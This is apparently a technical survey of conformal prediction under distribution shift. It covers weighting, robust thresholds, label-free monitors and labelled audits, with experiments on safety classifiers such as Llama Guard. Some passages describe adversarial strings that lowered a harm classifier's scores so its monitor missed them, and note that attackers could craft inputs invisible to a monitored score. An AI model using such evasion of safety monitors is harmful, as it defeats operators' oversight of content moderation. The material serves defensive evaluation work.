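Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, gives a way to check proposed weights as unlabelled traffic arrives. The team chooses some features of the inputs, such as length or the share of messages, and decides how large a mismatch it can accept for each. It then compares each feature's weighted average in the calibration data with its average in deployment, using confidence intervals that stay valid however often the team looks at them. The chance of ever approving weights with too large a mismatch is therefore at most a level chosen in advance. Approval covers only the chosen features and does not show that the labels still depend on the inputs in the same way.

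### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make the threshold depend on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases would be as informative is the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the 40 posts and messages above, the effective number of cases is 1,600/62.5, or about 26. In the wing-noise test, coverage varied more between random splits with the weighted method than with ordinary conformal prediction. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only the effective number of cases, its coverage varied about as much as the weighted method's.

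The loss is much larger if deployment inputs have few counterparts in the calibration data. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 labelled items are messages and the rest are posts, but half of the deployment items are messages. Each labelled message then gets a weight of 50 and each post about 0.5, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 40. For a new message and a 90% target, the threshold can exclude at most one of the ten labelled messages.

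If there are no messages in the calibration data, the density ratio is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Reweighting the posts can't show how the classifier behaves on messages. A guard calibrated only on English prompts has the same problem when users start writing in another language.

### When the label rule changes

Weighted conformal prediction requires P(Y given X) to stay the same, which severity shift often prevents. In the invented harm classifier, when the mean score of harmful items falls from 2 to 1, the probability of harm at z = 0 rises from 0.12 to 0.38. Weights based on z can correct how often each score occurs, but they keep the old probability of harm at each score.

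Even exact weights would therefore help very little here. Suppose half of the items are harmful both before and after the shift, and the target coverage is 90%. The old threshold covers 75.5% of items after the shift. With exact weights for z and unlimited data, coverage rises to 77.2% overall and only from 61% to 63% for harmful items. Coverage on the reweighted calibration data would be exactly 90%, so the team would see no sign of a problem.

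*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* makes the same point about sensors. If the appearance of each class changes but the class proportions don't, the probability of each label given the input may change, and density-ratio weights are not generally enough to restore coverage.

Reweighting can work better when the weights use more information about each input. If the full text of a message determines whether it is harmful, subtle harassment has the same label before and after it becomes common, so a team could give more weight to the subtle examples in its calibration data, if it has any. But a density ratio is much harder to estimate for full texts than for a single score, so the weights may be unreliable. The team could weight by the score alone instead, although the probability that a message with a given score is harmful may change.

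### A test on four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests weighted conformal prediction on four classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with eight and nine billion. The weights came from a logistic regression that separated calibration prompts from shifted ones using each classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside the classifier.

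Leong tested three kinds of shifted prompt: jailbreaks from public collections, harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased, and harmful prompts with a string of characters added to fool a classifier. The target was 90%, and coverage before the shift was between 88% and 91.5%. In each cell, the first figure is the change in coverage caused by the shift, in percentage points, and the second is the change when Leong added weights:

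| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Added strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −8.5, +16.0 | −51.5, +39.0 | −32.5, +2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | −9.0, +2.0 | −51.5, +0.5 | +2.0, 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | −35.0, +2.0 | −71.5, +1.5 | −26.0, +10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | −22.5, +7.5 | −72.5, +0.5 | −44.5, +6.0 |

Weighting helped DeBERTa on jailbreaks and paraphrases but did little for the other three classifiers. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and with only 300 calibration prompts, the logistic regression separated the two groups perfectly and gave every calibration prompt a weight near zero. Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they all ended up at 0.1. Equal weights count every calibration score the same, so the method was almost the same as ordinary conformal prediction.

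The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, the maximum, because all the weights were equal. It would be the same whether they were equal because nothing had changed or because the estimator had failed, so a team should also check how many weights are at the limit.

Most of the small gains in the table may come from Leong giving every new prompt a weight of 1. The 300 calibration weights of 0.1 add up to 30, so the total is 31, and 90% of that is 27.9, or 93% of the calibration weight. The threshold therefore rises slightly for any prompt. In Tibshirani and colleagues' version, the new prompt has its own estimated weight, which would probably have been at the upper limit of 10. The total would then be 40, and the 30 units of calibration weight could not reach the required 36. Every set would have contained both labels, which is useless but makes the failure obvious.

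Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample size fell to about 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure whether PCA restores coverage on the other two kinds of shift. An effective sample of 20 is also very small, since coverage from 20 ordinary calibration cases typically varies by six or seven percentage points.

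The coverage figures are hard to interpret because all the calibration prompts were benign and all the shifted ones were harmful. The labels changed along with the inputs, so this was not covariate shift, and the calibration data had no harmful examples to give more weight to. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation gave benign prompts scores near zero, so with a threshold fitted only on those prompts, a set would include "harmful" only if the classifier was almost certain. Some prompts that the classifier would have flagged may therefore count as uncovered. Weighting could still raise coverage by loosening the threshold until more sets included both labels. Leong did not measure set size, so DeBERTa's 98.5% coverage of jailbreaks after weighting may have come from many sets that included both labels and so did not separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

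In a manual check, about 14% to 20% of the paraphrases were actually refusals by GPT-4o, but the test still counted them as harmful. The method also differed from the theorem in other ways, such as using the highest calibration score instead of an infinite threshold when the accumulated weight never reached the target. Leong calls the method a heuristic without a coverage guarantee.

The collapse of the weights is better established, because it depends only on the inputs. But the test made collapse more likely, because a safety classifier's embeddings are meant to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, which here also meant separating shifted prompts from calibration prompts. Real traffic would mix harmful and benign prompts.

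A control experiment suggests that the mixture would not solve the problem entirely. Leong split benign prompts at random into two groups, so there was no shift between them. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the logistic regression still told the groups apart 94% of the time on its training prompts but did no better than chance on new ones. It had memorized the prompts, and 30% of the weights fell to the limit. DeBERTa's weights did not collapse in this test, and Leong did not test the two larger classifiers. Testing the weight-estimating classifier on held-out inputs would reveal this kind of memorization.

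### Fixed weights and a bound on the loss

Another approach is to choose the weights in advance, using judgement about which old cases are most relevant, and to calculate how much coverage could be lost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure the shift by total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the cases are independent, their bound is

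$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

where d_i is the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and can't depend on the data. The bound covers every kind of shift, including severity shift. A version that uses only the nonconformity scores can be much tighter, because it ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect the scores.

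Suppose traffic drifts steadily, so that the distance to the newest case is 0.0001 for the previous case, 0.0002 for the one before it, and so on. With 1,000 equally weighted cases and a 90% target, the bound allows coverage to fall 10 percentage points below the target. If each case instead has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the allowed loss falls to 2 points. But the effective sample size also falls, from 1,000 to about 200, so coverage varies more between calibration sets. Setting all the weights to zero would reduce the allowed loss to zero, but every prediction set would then contain every label.

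If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights don't reduce coverage below the target, but errors in estimated density ratios can reduce coverage even when there is no shift. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while Barber and colleagues' weighted method stayed close to it.

The main difficulty is that the distances are unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate total-variation distance without knowing the two densities. We know both densities in the invented harm classifier. When the mean of the harmful scores falls from 2 to 1, the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.38. Under a simpler bound, for calibration cases that all come from one distribution, coverage can fall by at most this distance, so at least 52%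 of harmful items stay covered. Actual coverage is 61%. The more general bound guarantees only 28%, even in its sharper form, because it also allows every calibration case to come from a different distribution.

### Widening the sets for a stated shift

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) let the user state how large a shift to allow for, then raise the threshold until coverage meets the target for every shift up to that size. They prove that this worst-case threshold is an ordinary conformal threshold with a higher coverage target, which depends on the original target and the stated shift but not on the data.

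The calculation is easiest for total-variation distance. According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), a threshold with coverage β on the old data covers at least β − r after any shift of distance r. To guarantee 90% coverage after a shift of up to 0.05, a team would use the 95% threshold. If the shift could be 0.10 or more, the team would need 100% coverage on the old data, and with enough unseen extreme cases, only an infinite threshold guarantees 90% coverage.

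Cauchois and colleagues use measures that penalize large density ratios more heavily, so the higher target stays below 100% however large the shift. One of them, the chi-squared divergence, is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. If it is at most ρ, the worst-case coverage is

$$\beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

In the harm classifier, the fall in the mean of the harmful scores from 2 to 1 has a divergence of 0.86. A team that allowed for exactly this much would need a 99.5% threshold for the harmful class. The table compares this with the old class-wise threshold and with one fitted to the milder items themselves:

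| Threshold for "harmful" | Lowest z that includes "harmful" | Coverage of milder harmful items | Benign items with "harmful" in their set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 90% threshold | 0.72 | 61% | 24% |
| Old data, allowing for the shift | −0.56 | 94% | 71% |
| New labelled data | −0.28 | 90% | 61% |

Most of the extra false alarms occur because the harm is milder. Even with perfect new labels, 61% of benign items would have "harmful" in their set. Using old data adds another 10 percentage points, and would require at least 190 harmful calibration items for a finite threshold, compared with nine for an ordinary 90% target.

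The team would still have to know the size of the shift. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate a plausible size but describe it as a heuristic. If the team underestimates the shift, the guarantee fails, and if it overestimates the shift, the prediction sets become larger than necessary.

The worst case is also pessimistic because most shifts don't change the scores in the most damaging way. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes Cauchois and colleagues' method for treating changes in the inputs and in the label rule as one joint shift, and gets smaller prediction sets by handling them separately. This suits a team with unlabelled deployment inputs, because it can measure the change in the inputs and only has to guess how much the label rule has changed.

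### Using predictions in place of labels

Other methods set the threshold using unlabelled deployment inputs. The simplest, pseudo-calibration, treats the classifier's predictions as the true labels. This makes the threshold too low, because the predicted label always has the lowest nonconformity score. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* points out that, with its choice of score, the sets then contain at most one label, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

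The paper proposes keeping the prediction where the classifier is confident and using a random label where it is uncertain. Random labels tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold. The method uses labelled old data to decide how uncertain the classifier must be before it switches. The table shows coverage for an 80% target, with the average number of labels per set in brackets, on noisy versions of two standard image collections that each have ten classes:

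| Test images | Old threshold | Predictions as labels | Some random labels | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.9 | 51.5% (0.9) | 49.5% (0.8) | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, noise 1.5 | 30.0% (0.8) | 29.1% (0.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| MNIST, noise 2.0 | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |

Random labels helped a lot in every row, but the result ranged from 11 points above the target to 27 points below it. Without labels from the noisy images, a team would not know where in that range its result fell.

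*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* learns weights for the old cases from the scores of all possible labels on the new inputs. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these, which bounds how far the unknown distribution of true scores can be from the old one. The method chooses the weights that minimize this bound. The bound can be loose, particularly if the classifier gives very different scores to different labels.

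*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) considers the case where one sensor replaces another and unlabelled pairs of images show the same scene through both. A model trained on these pairs converts the old labelled images to the new format, and the converted images and their original labels are then used to set the conformal threshold. Two corrections deal with imperfect conversion. One reweights the converted images, using the effective sample size as a warning sign. The other compares the classifier's uncertainty on converted and real images and raises the coverage target by the size of the gap plus a margin for sampling error.

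That margin is large for small samples. With 1,000 images on each side and 95% confidence, it is about 0.094, so a 90% target becomes 99.4% even if the measured gap is zero. With 10,000 images on each side, the target becomes 93%. The correction also assumes that a change in the classifier's uncertainty reflects a change in the true labels' scores. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Doula proves that no label-free method can give informative sets for every possible shift.

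### Temperatures that depend on the input

A single fitted temperature applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) instead vary the temperature in systems that detect objects around a self-driving car. They estimate how common the detector's internal features for each object were in the training data, then adjust the temperature accordingly within a fixed range. This gave better calibration than the standard methods on both ordinary and shifted data, for a camera-based detector and a laser-based one.

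An approach like this can respond to heavy rain or snow because the features look unusual. It is less suited to harm that becomes milder. In the harm classifier, milder harmful items score closer to benign items, which are common in the calibration data, so a score-based method would treat many of these harmful items as typical. Like a single temperature, it also can't move the score at which the two classes are equally likely.

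## Can monitoring without labels show that a guarantee has failed?

A team needs labels to measure coverage directly. Inputs and scores are available immediately, so many monitors track those and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. An alarm is evidence that the traffic has changed, but the coverage guarantee may still hold. Some changes that break the guarantee raise no alarm.

### A sliding-window test on scores

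The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers. For every value x, it finds the share of each set that is at or below x, and its statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares:

$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr|$$

If 70% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 40% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. The monitor that Leong tested on safety classifiers works as follows:

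1. Store the first 100 scores as the reference, and never update them.
2. Keep the latest 100 scores in a window, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. Compute D after each new score.
4. Raise an alarm if D is above a threshold.

The monitor repeats the test at every step, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm, so the usual critical values don't give a suitable threshold. Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. About 3% of ordinary streams in deployment should then cause a false alarm, provided they resemble those 50 streams and are about the same length.

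### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale has a bound on false alarms that holds for a stream of any length. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide when a model needs retraining. Each new case gets a score. Its p-value is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are lower than the new one, with a random number to break ties. If 90 of 99 earlier scores are lower and the other 9 are higher, the p-value is between 0.90 and 0.91. If the cases are exchangeable, the rank argument behind split conformal prediction shows that the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

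Now imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Each bet multiplies the money staked on it by

$$f_\varepsilon(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \varepsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

With ε = −1, the gambler bets on low p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With ε = 1 these multipliers are reversed, and with ε = 0 the gambler doesn't bet. Vovk and colleagues split the capital equally between the three options and redistribute 1% of it evenly among them at every step. If the scores fall after a change, the bets on low p-values keep winning. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row multiply the capital on that option by more than 100.

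If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. A gambler who stops on reaching 100 still has an expected capital of at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. For any threshold c, this result, called Ville's inequality, is

$$P(\text{capital ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

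An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding if nothing changes. This bound requires the unchanged stream to be exchangeable. Daily cycles or a burst of messages from one user break exchangeability even if the classifier works as well as before.

The method can also be slow to detect a late change, because the capital shrinks while nothing changes and must first recover those losses. Vovk and colleagues' remedy is to divide the current capital by its lowest past value, a conformal version of the standard CUSUM procedure. This weakens the guarantee, which then ensures only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. Scores from after the change also join the comparison set, so the new p-values gradually become uniform again and the capital stops growing. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that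 existing conformal martingales can take a long time to detect a change.

Without labels, the score can depend only on the input. Vovk and colleagues tried one such score, the distance from a new case to the nearest training example, on a model trained to predict the quality of white wine. When the data switched to red wine, the median delay before the alarm was 29 wines at a threshold of 100. Scores that compared predictions with true quality ratings took between 55 and 720 wines, depending on the model and the score. The distance score was fastest, but it does not depend on the model's errors.

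### Detecting a change in 800 runs

Leong's main experiment tested the KS monitor on the four safety classifiers from the reweighting test: DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, versions in Singlish (the English-based creole of Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless documents, public jailbreaks, or harmful prompts with an added string that fools DeBERTa. The experiment ran each combination of classifier and shift with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

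The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every stream that contained a change. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised none on a paired stream of harmless prompts. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs therefore failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the paired stream.

The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It ranged across classifiers and shifts from about 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish. The false-alarm rate on the paired harmless streams was 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates may be too low, because the paired streams share prompts with the streams that set the thresholds.

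These false-alarm rates are also per stream of 500 prompts, which a busy service may receive in seconds. Even at a rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent streams is 87%.

When Leong combined harmless prompts from several sources, including general chat, programming and creative writing, and ran them through DeBERTa, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new threshold on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%, so an operator should choose the threshold using the full range of traffic it expects.

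The 86.8% refers to a constructed change in scores, not to a loss of accuracy. Most shifted prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so a perfect classifier's scores would also have risen and set off the alarm. The alarm can also go off without harmful text. The test cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long documents, but the average delay before an alarm on these streams was still only 25 to 47 prompts.

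The monitor did worst when the classifier failed. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts whose added strings had lowered DeBERTa's scores to about 0.01, the same range as harmless prompts. DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Detection is hard in any case because 22 prompts fill less than a quarter of a 100-score window. But Llama Guard's scores rose on the same prompts, and its monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

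Leong also tried a martingale that compared each new score with a fixed set of 500 scores from harmless prompts. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% for every classifier, without a separate threshold for each, although Leong did not prove that Ville's inequality applies when the same 500 scores are used repeatedly. For some classifiers, it was much less sensitive than the KS monitor. When 20% of the prompts were shifted, it detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard streams, compared with 97% for the KS monitor.

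### When a shift does not break the guarantee

The invented harm classifier shows why the size of a shift is a poor guide to lost coverage. The table assumes class-wise thresholds with a 90% target and gives the KS statistic for unlimited data:

| Change in the traffic | KS statistic for z | Coverage of harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share falls from 50% to 10% | 0.27 | stays at 90% |
| Harm becomes milder, with 50% of items harmful | 0.19 | falls to 61% |
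| Harm becomes milder, with 1% of items harmful | 0.004 | falls to 61% |

The largest change in the scores makes the Platt probabilities wrong but leaves the coverage guarantee intact, while the smallest reduces coverage by 29 percentage points. A single KS test at the 5% level would need roughly 250,000 scores in the window and as many in the reference to detect a gap of 0.004. In realistic traffic, most scores come from benign items, which mask changes in the scores of harmful ones.

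Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found the same disconnect in supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of the eight tasks was to predict one detail of an order, such as its payment terms or the sales office responsible. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) on records from before February 2020, set conformal thresholds on records from February to July, and tested on later records. The prediction sets used the cumulative score and had a coverage target of 90%. The coverage figures are averages over 50 models per task. The last column gives the KS statistic between the calibration and test scores of the true labels, for one model per task.

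| Task | Importance of top feature | Coverage before | Coverage after | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| Shipping conditions | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 0.96 |
| Shipping point | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 0.51 |
| Sales group | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 0.68 |
| Sales office | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 0.56 |
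| Plant | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 0.74 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 0.63 |

Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points across the eight tasks. Three standard tests for a change in the data flagged every task, but the rank correlation between their readings and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. One of them, a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones, was more than 99.9% accurate on every task. Another, the population stability index, flagged all eight only because Lee used a cut-off of 0.002 instead of the conventional 0.1.

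Even a monitor with true labels can mislead if it uses the KS statistic. That statistic is the largest gap between the two score distributions, but coverage depends only on the gap at the conformal threshold. The sales-office task had the highest KS statistic but lost almost no coverage. Its scores averaged 1.00 in both periods, so nearly all of them must have moved by a tiny amount.

In the shipping-point task, average coverage across the 50 models fell to 72.7%, but the median model still had 89.9% coverage. All the models received the same inputs, so a test on the inputs would give the same result for the models that kept their coverage and those that lost it.

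Falling confidence would not have been a reliable warning either, because the models became more confident on the new records in the three tasks that lost more than 70 points. Lee's explanation is that the models relied on one feature, such as a document number, whose values were almost all new in the later records.

### Predicting which models will fail

Lee's diagnostic measures this reliance before deployment. SHAP values divide each prediction among the input features according to how much each one contributed. If φ₁ is the average size of the largest contributor's SHAP values and the sum covers all features, the concentration is

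$$C = \frac{\phi_1}{\sum_j \phi_j}$$

Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83 across the eight tasks, and 0.85 after Lee added eight data sets from other fields. With a cut-off of 40%, it flagged five of the six data sets that lost more than 15 points of coverage, and wrongly flagged the sales-office task. That task also depended heavily on one feature, but many of that feature's values appeared in both periods.

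These results are weaker than they look. Lee chose the cut-off using the eight supply-chain tasks. Of the other eight data sets, only two lost more than 15 points of coverage, and the cut-off caught only one of them. Four had no real shift, so they would have kept their coverage whatever their concentration. The diagnostic also depends on the type of model. On the supply-chain tasks, the correlation was 0.43 for a neural network and 0.30 for a random forest, so the diagnostic is unlikely to help with safety classifiers built on language models.

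Other methods try to detect harm from unlabelled data after deployment. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed changes on old labelled data to estimate how well the model now performs. They separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the inputs, because both can produce the same shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models instead of testing for a change in the data, because such tests raise false alarms when the change is harmless.

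*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) applies the disagreement idea to neural networks pretrained for tables, such as TabICL. The method briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of old labelled cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are unfamiliar, the network can do both, so a low error on the old cases triggers the alarm.

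Across 14 data sets, this method matched or beat the alternatives on harmful shifts and handled harmless shifts better. But the theorem behind it covers only extreme shifts, and the theorem's main condition failed on all ten data sets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. The method may also miss milder harm, as may temperatures that depend on the input.

### Changes that leave the p-values uniform

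A martingale uses only the p-values, which depend only on the order of the scores. If the distribution of independent cases changes but the distribution of their scores does not, the p-values stay uniform and no betting strategy can win. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs such a change for pairs (x, y) from a two-variable normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The score is the probability density of y given x, the ideal score for predicting y.

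When the means moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the capital passed 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to (20, 10) instead, the capital did not grow, although the old and new data formed two separate clusters. The point (20, 10) lies on the line y = x/2, which gives the best prediction of y under the old distribution, so the typical distance between y and its prediction did not change, and neither did the scores.

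In this example the missing alarm did no harm, because the prediction intervals kept their coverage and width. The martingale used the true value of y and the same score as the intervals, so a shift that does not change the score's distribution does not change coverage either. If the score does not use the label, the absence of an alarm no longer implies that coverage has held.

A follow-up, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), shows that a monitor without labels can miss a complete loss of coverage. The experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier with 92.6% accuracy and monitored it with a martingale whose score was the highest probability the classifier gave to any digit. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in the stream with a letter that had almost the same score, chosen at random from the five closest. The martingale behaved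 as it did on ordinary digits. But the classifier could predict only digits, so all its predictions for the letters were wrong, and no prediction set could contain the true label.

The harm classifier can fail in the same way without any new kind of input. Suppose half the items are harmful, and a fifth of the harmful items begin to score like benign ones while a fifth of the benign items begin to score like harmful ones. The distribution of z doesn't change, but coverage in each class falls from 90% to 77%.

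Monitoring without labels can miss a change in how the labels depend on the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) simulates a classifier that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. When a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children, the ages of the patients don't change, so a martingale based on inputs alone raises no alarm, while one that also uses the outcomes does.

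Monitoring several scores at once leaves fewer shifts that the monitor can't detect. But testing each score separately requires a stricter threshold to keep the false-alarm rate down, which delays detection. Hallberg Szabadváry shows that one score, the ratio of the new density to the old one, is enough to detect a particular shift, but a team would need to know the shift in advance. An attacker who knows which score is monitored could also choose inputs that leave that score's distribution unchanged.

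Unlabelled data can bound coverage without any assumption about the shift, but the bounds are usually wide. With two labels, the bounds in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* depend on how many labels each prediction set contains. A set with both labels must contain the true one, an empty set cannot, and a set with one label may or may not. Before harm becomes milder, 13.6% of the harm classifier's sets have both labels and none are empty, so coverage must be between 13.6% and 100%. Afterwards, the lower bound rises to 18%, while actual coverage falls from 90% to 75.5%.

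## How many new labels does it take to restore reliability?

Unlabelled traffic can show that something has changed, but a team usually needs labelled deployment items to find the new threshold. Sixteen labels can be enough to fit a rough temperature, but a guarantee for a rare class can take thousands.

### Two deployments that look the same

Weijia Han and colleagues prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that two deployments can produce identical unlabelled data and still need different thresholds. Suppose a new slang makes up 5% of a moderator's traffic, and the classifier rates every slang message as almost certainly benign. Familiar kinds of harmful message make up another 10%, and the current threshold covers 90% of those.

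If the slang is harmless, the threshold still works. If every slang message is harmful, slang makes up a third of harmful messages and coverage of the harmful class is only 60%. The messages are the same in both cases, so a method without labels must treat them the same way. To cover 90% of harmful messages when the slang is harmful, it must include "harmful" in the prediction sets of at least 70% of slang messages. If the slang is harmless, those are all false alarms. More unlabelled messages would only give a better estimate of how common the slang is.

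An assumption that links the old data to the new can rule out one of the two cases. Under covariate shift, slang messages are as likely to be harmful as they were in the old data, so old labelled examples of the slang, if there are any, show which case holds. Under label shift, slang's share of the harmful class can't rise to a third, so class-wise thresholds from the old data still work. A limit on the size of the shift also helps. Han and colleagues give these as examples, not a complete list. The label-free repairs described earlier all depend on some assumption of this kind.

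Probabilities have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab consider a deployment in which all items look alike and the chance of a positive label is either 1/4 or 3/4. Any probability a method outputs is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

### Setting thresholds from a labelled audit

Han and colleagues' remedy is to label a sample of deployment items and compute a separate threshold for each class. With K classes, a coverage target of 1 − α and a permitted failure probability of δ, the audit works as follows:

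1. Collect m labelled deployment items from the class and sort the nonconformity scores of their true label.
2. Find the smallest rank k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1 − α has at most a δ/(2K) chance of reaching k.
3. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold. If no rank qualifies, use an infinite threshold.

Each score has a 90% chance of being at or below the ideal 90% threshold, so the number of scores at or below it, out of m, follows a binomial distribution. The kth smallest score is too low only if at least k of the m scores fall below the ideal threshold, and step 2 makes that unlikely. Dividing δ among the classes makes the guarantee hold for all of them at once. The factor of 2 reserves half of δ for a second guarantee, which limits how far the thresholds can overshoot.

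The highest possible rank is m, so a finite threshold requires (1 − α)^m to be at most δ/(2K), or

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\alpha)\bigr)}$$

For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the minimum is 74 labels per class with 60 classes, or 4,440 in total, and 42 per class with two classes. The minimum per class rises slowly with the number of classes but sharply with the coverage target, reaching 437 for 99% coverage with two classes.

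An ordinary class-wise threshold computed from nine labels, the minimum, gives the class less than 90% coverage for 39% of calibration sets and less than 80% for 13%. The audit protects against such unlucky samples but makes the prediction sets larger. The table shows this effect for the invented harm classifier after the mean score of harmful items has fallen from 2 to 1. The figures are medians over possible audits.

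| Labelled harmful items | Rank used | Coverage of harmful items | Benign items with "harmful" in their set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42nd | 98.4% | 87% |
| 100 | 97th | 96.3% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 922nd | 92.1% | 66% |
| Unlimited | – | 90% | 61% |

With the minimum of 42 labels, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and the prediction sets are of little use for moderation. Halving the error in a threshold takes about four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

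Most of the labeling effort often goes into finding the harmful items. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of about 4,200 items contains 42 harmful ones on average, but nearly half of such samples contain fewer, and the threshold is then infinite. To have a 95% chance of finding 42, the team would have to label about 5,300 items. Han and colleagues simulated the same problem with 345 classes, the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. They drew enough items to give every class its minimum of 91 if the classes had been equally common, but on average 59% of the thresholds were infinite.

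### When old thresholds are good enough

New labels may be unnecessary if class-wise thresholds from the old data still work. Han and colleagues tested this on six shifts. For recognizing human actions from recordings of body movement, the shifts were new people, new camera angles, and a different sensor. For images, they were added noise, a move from clip art to photographs, and a move from sketches to photographs. In each cell, the first figure is for a single old threshold and the second is for class-wise old thresholds. The target coverage is 90%.

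| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88.1%, 88.1% | 73.5%, 81.0% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 3.9, 4.7 |
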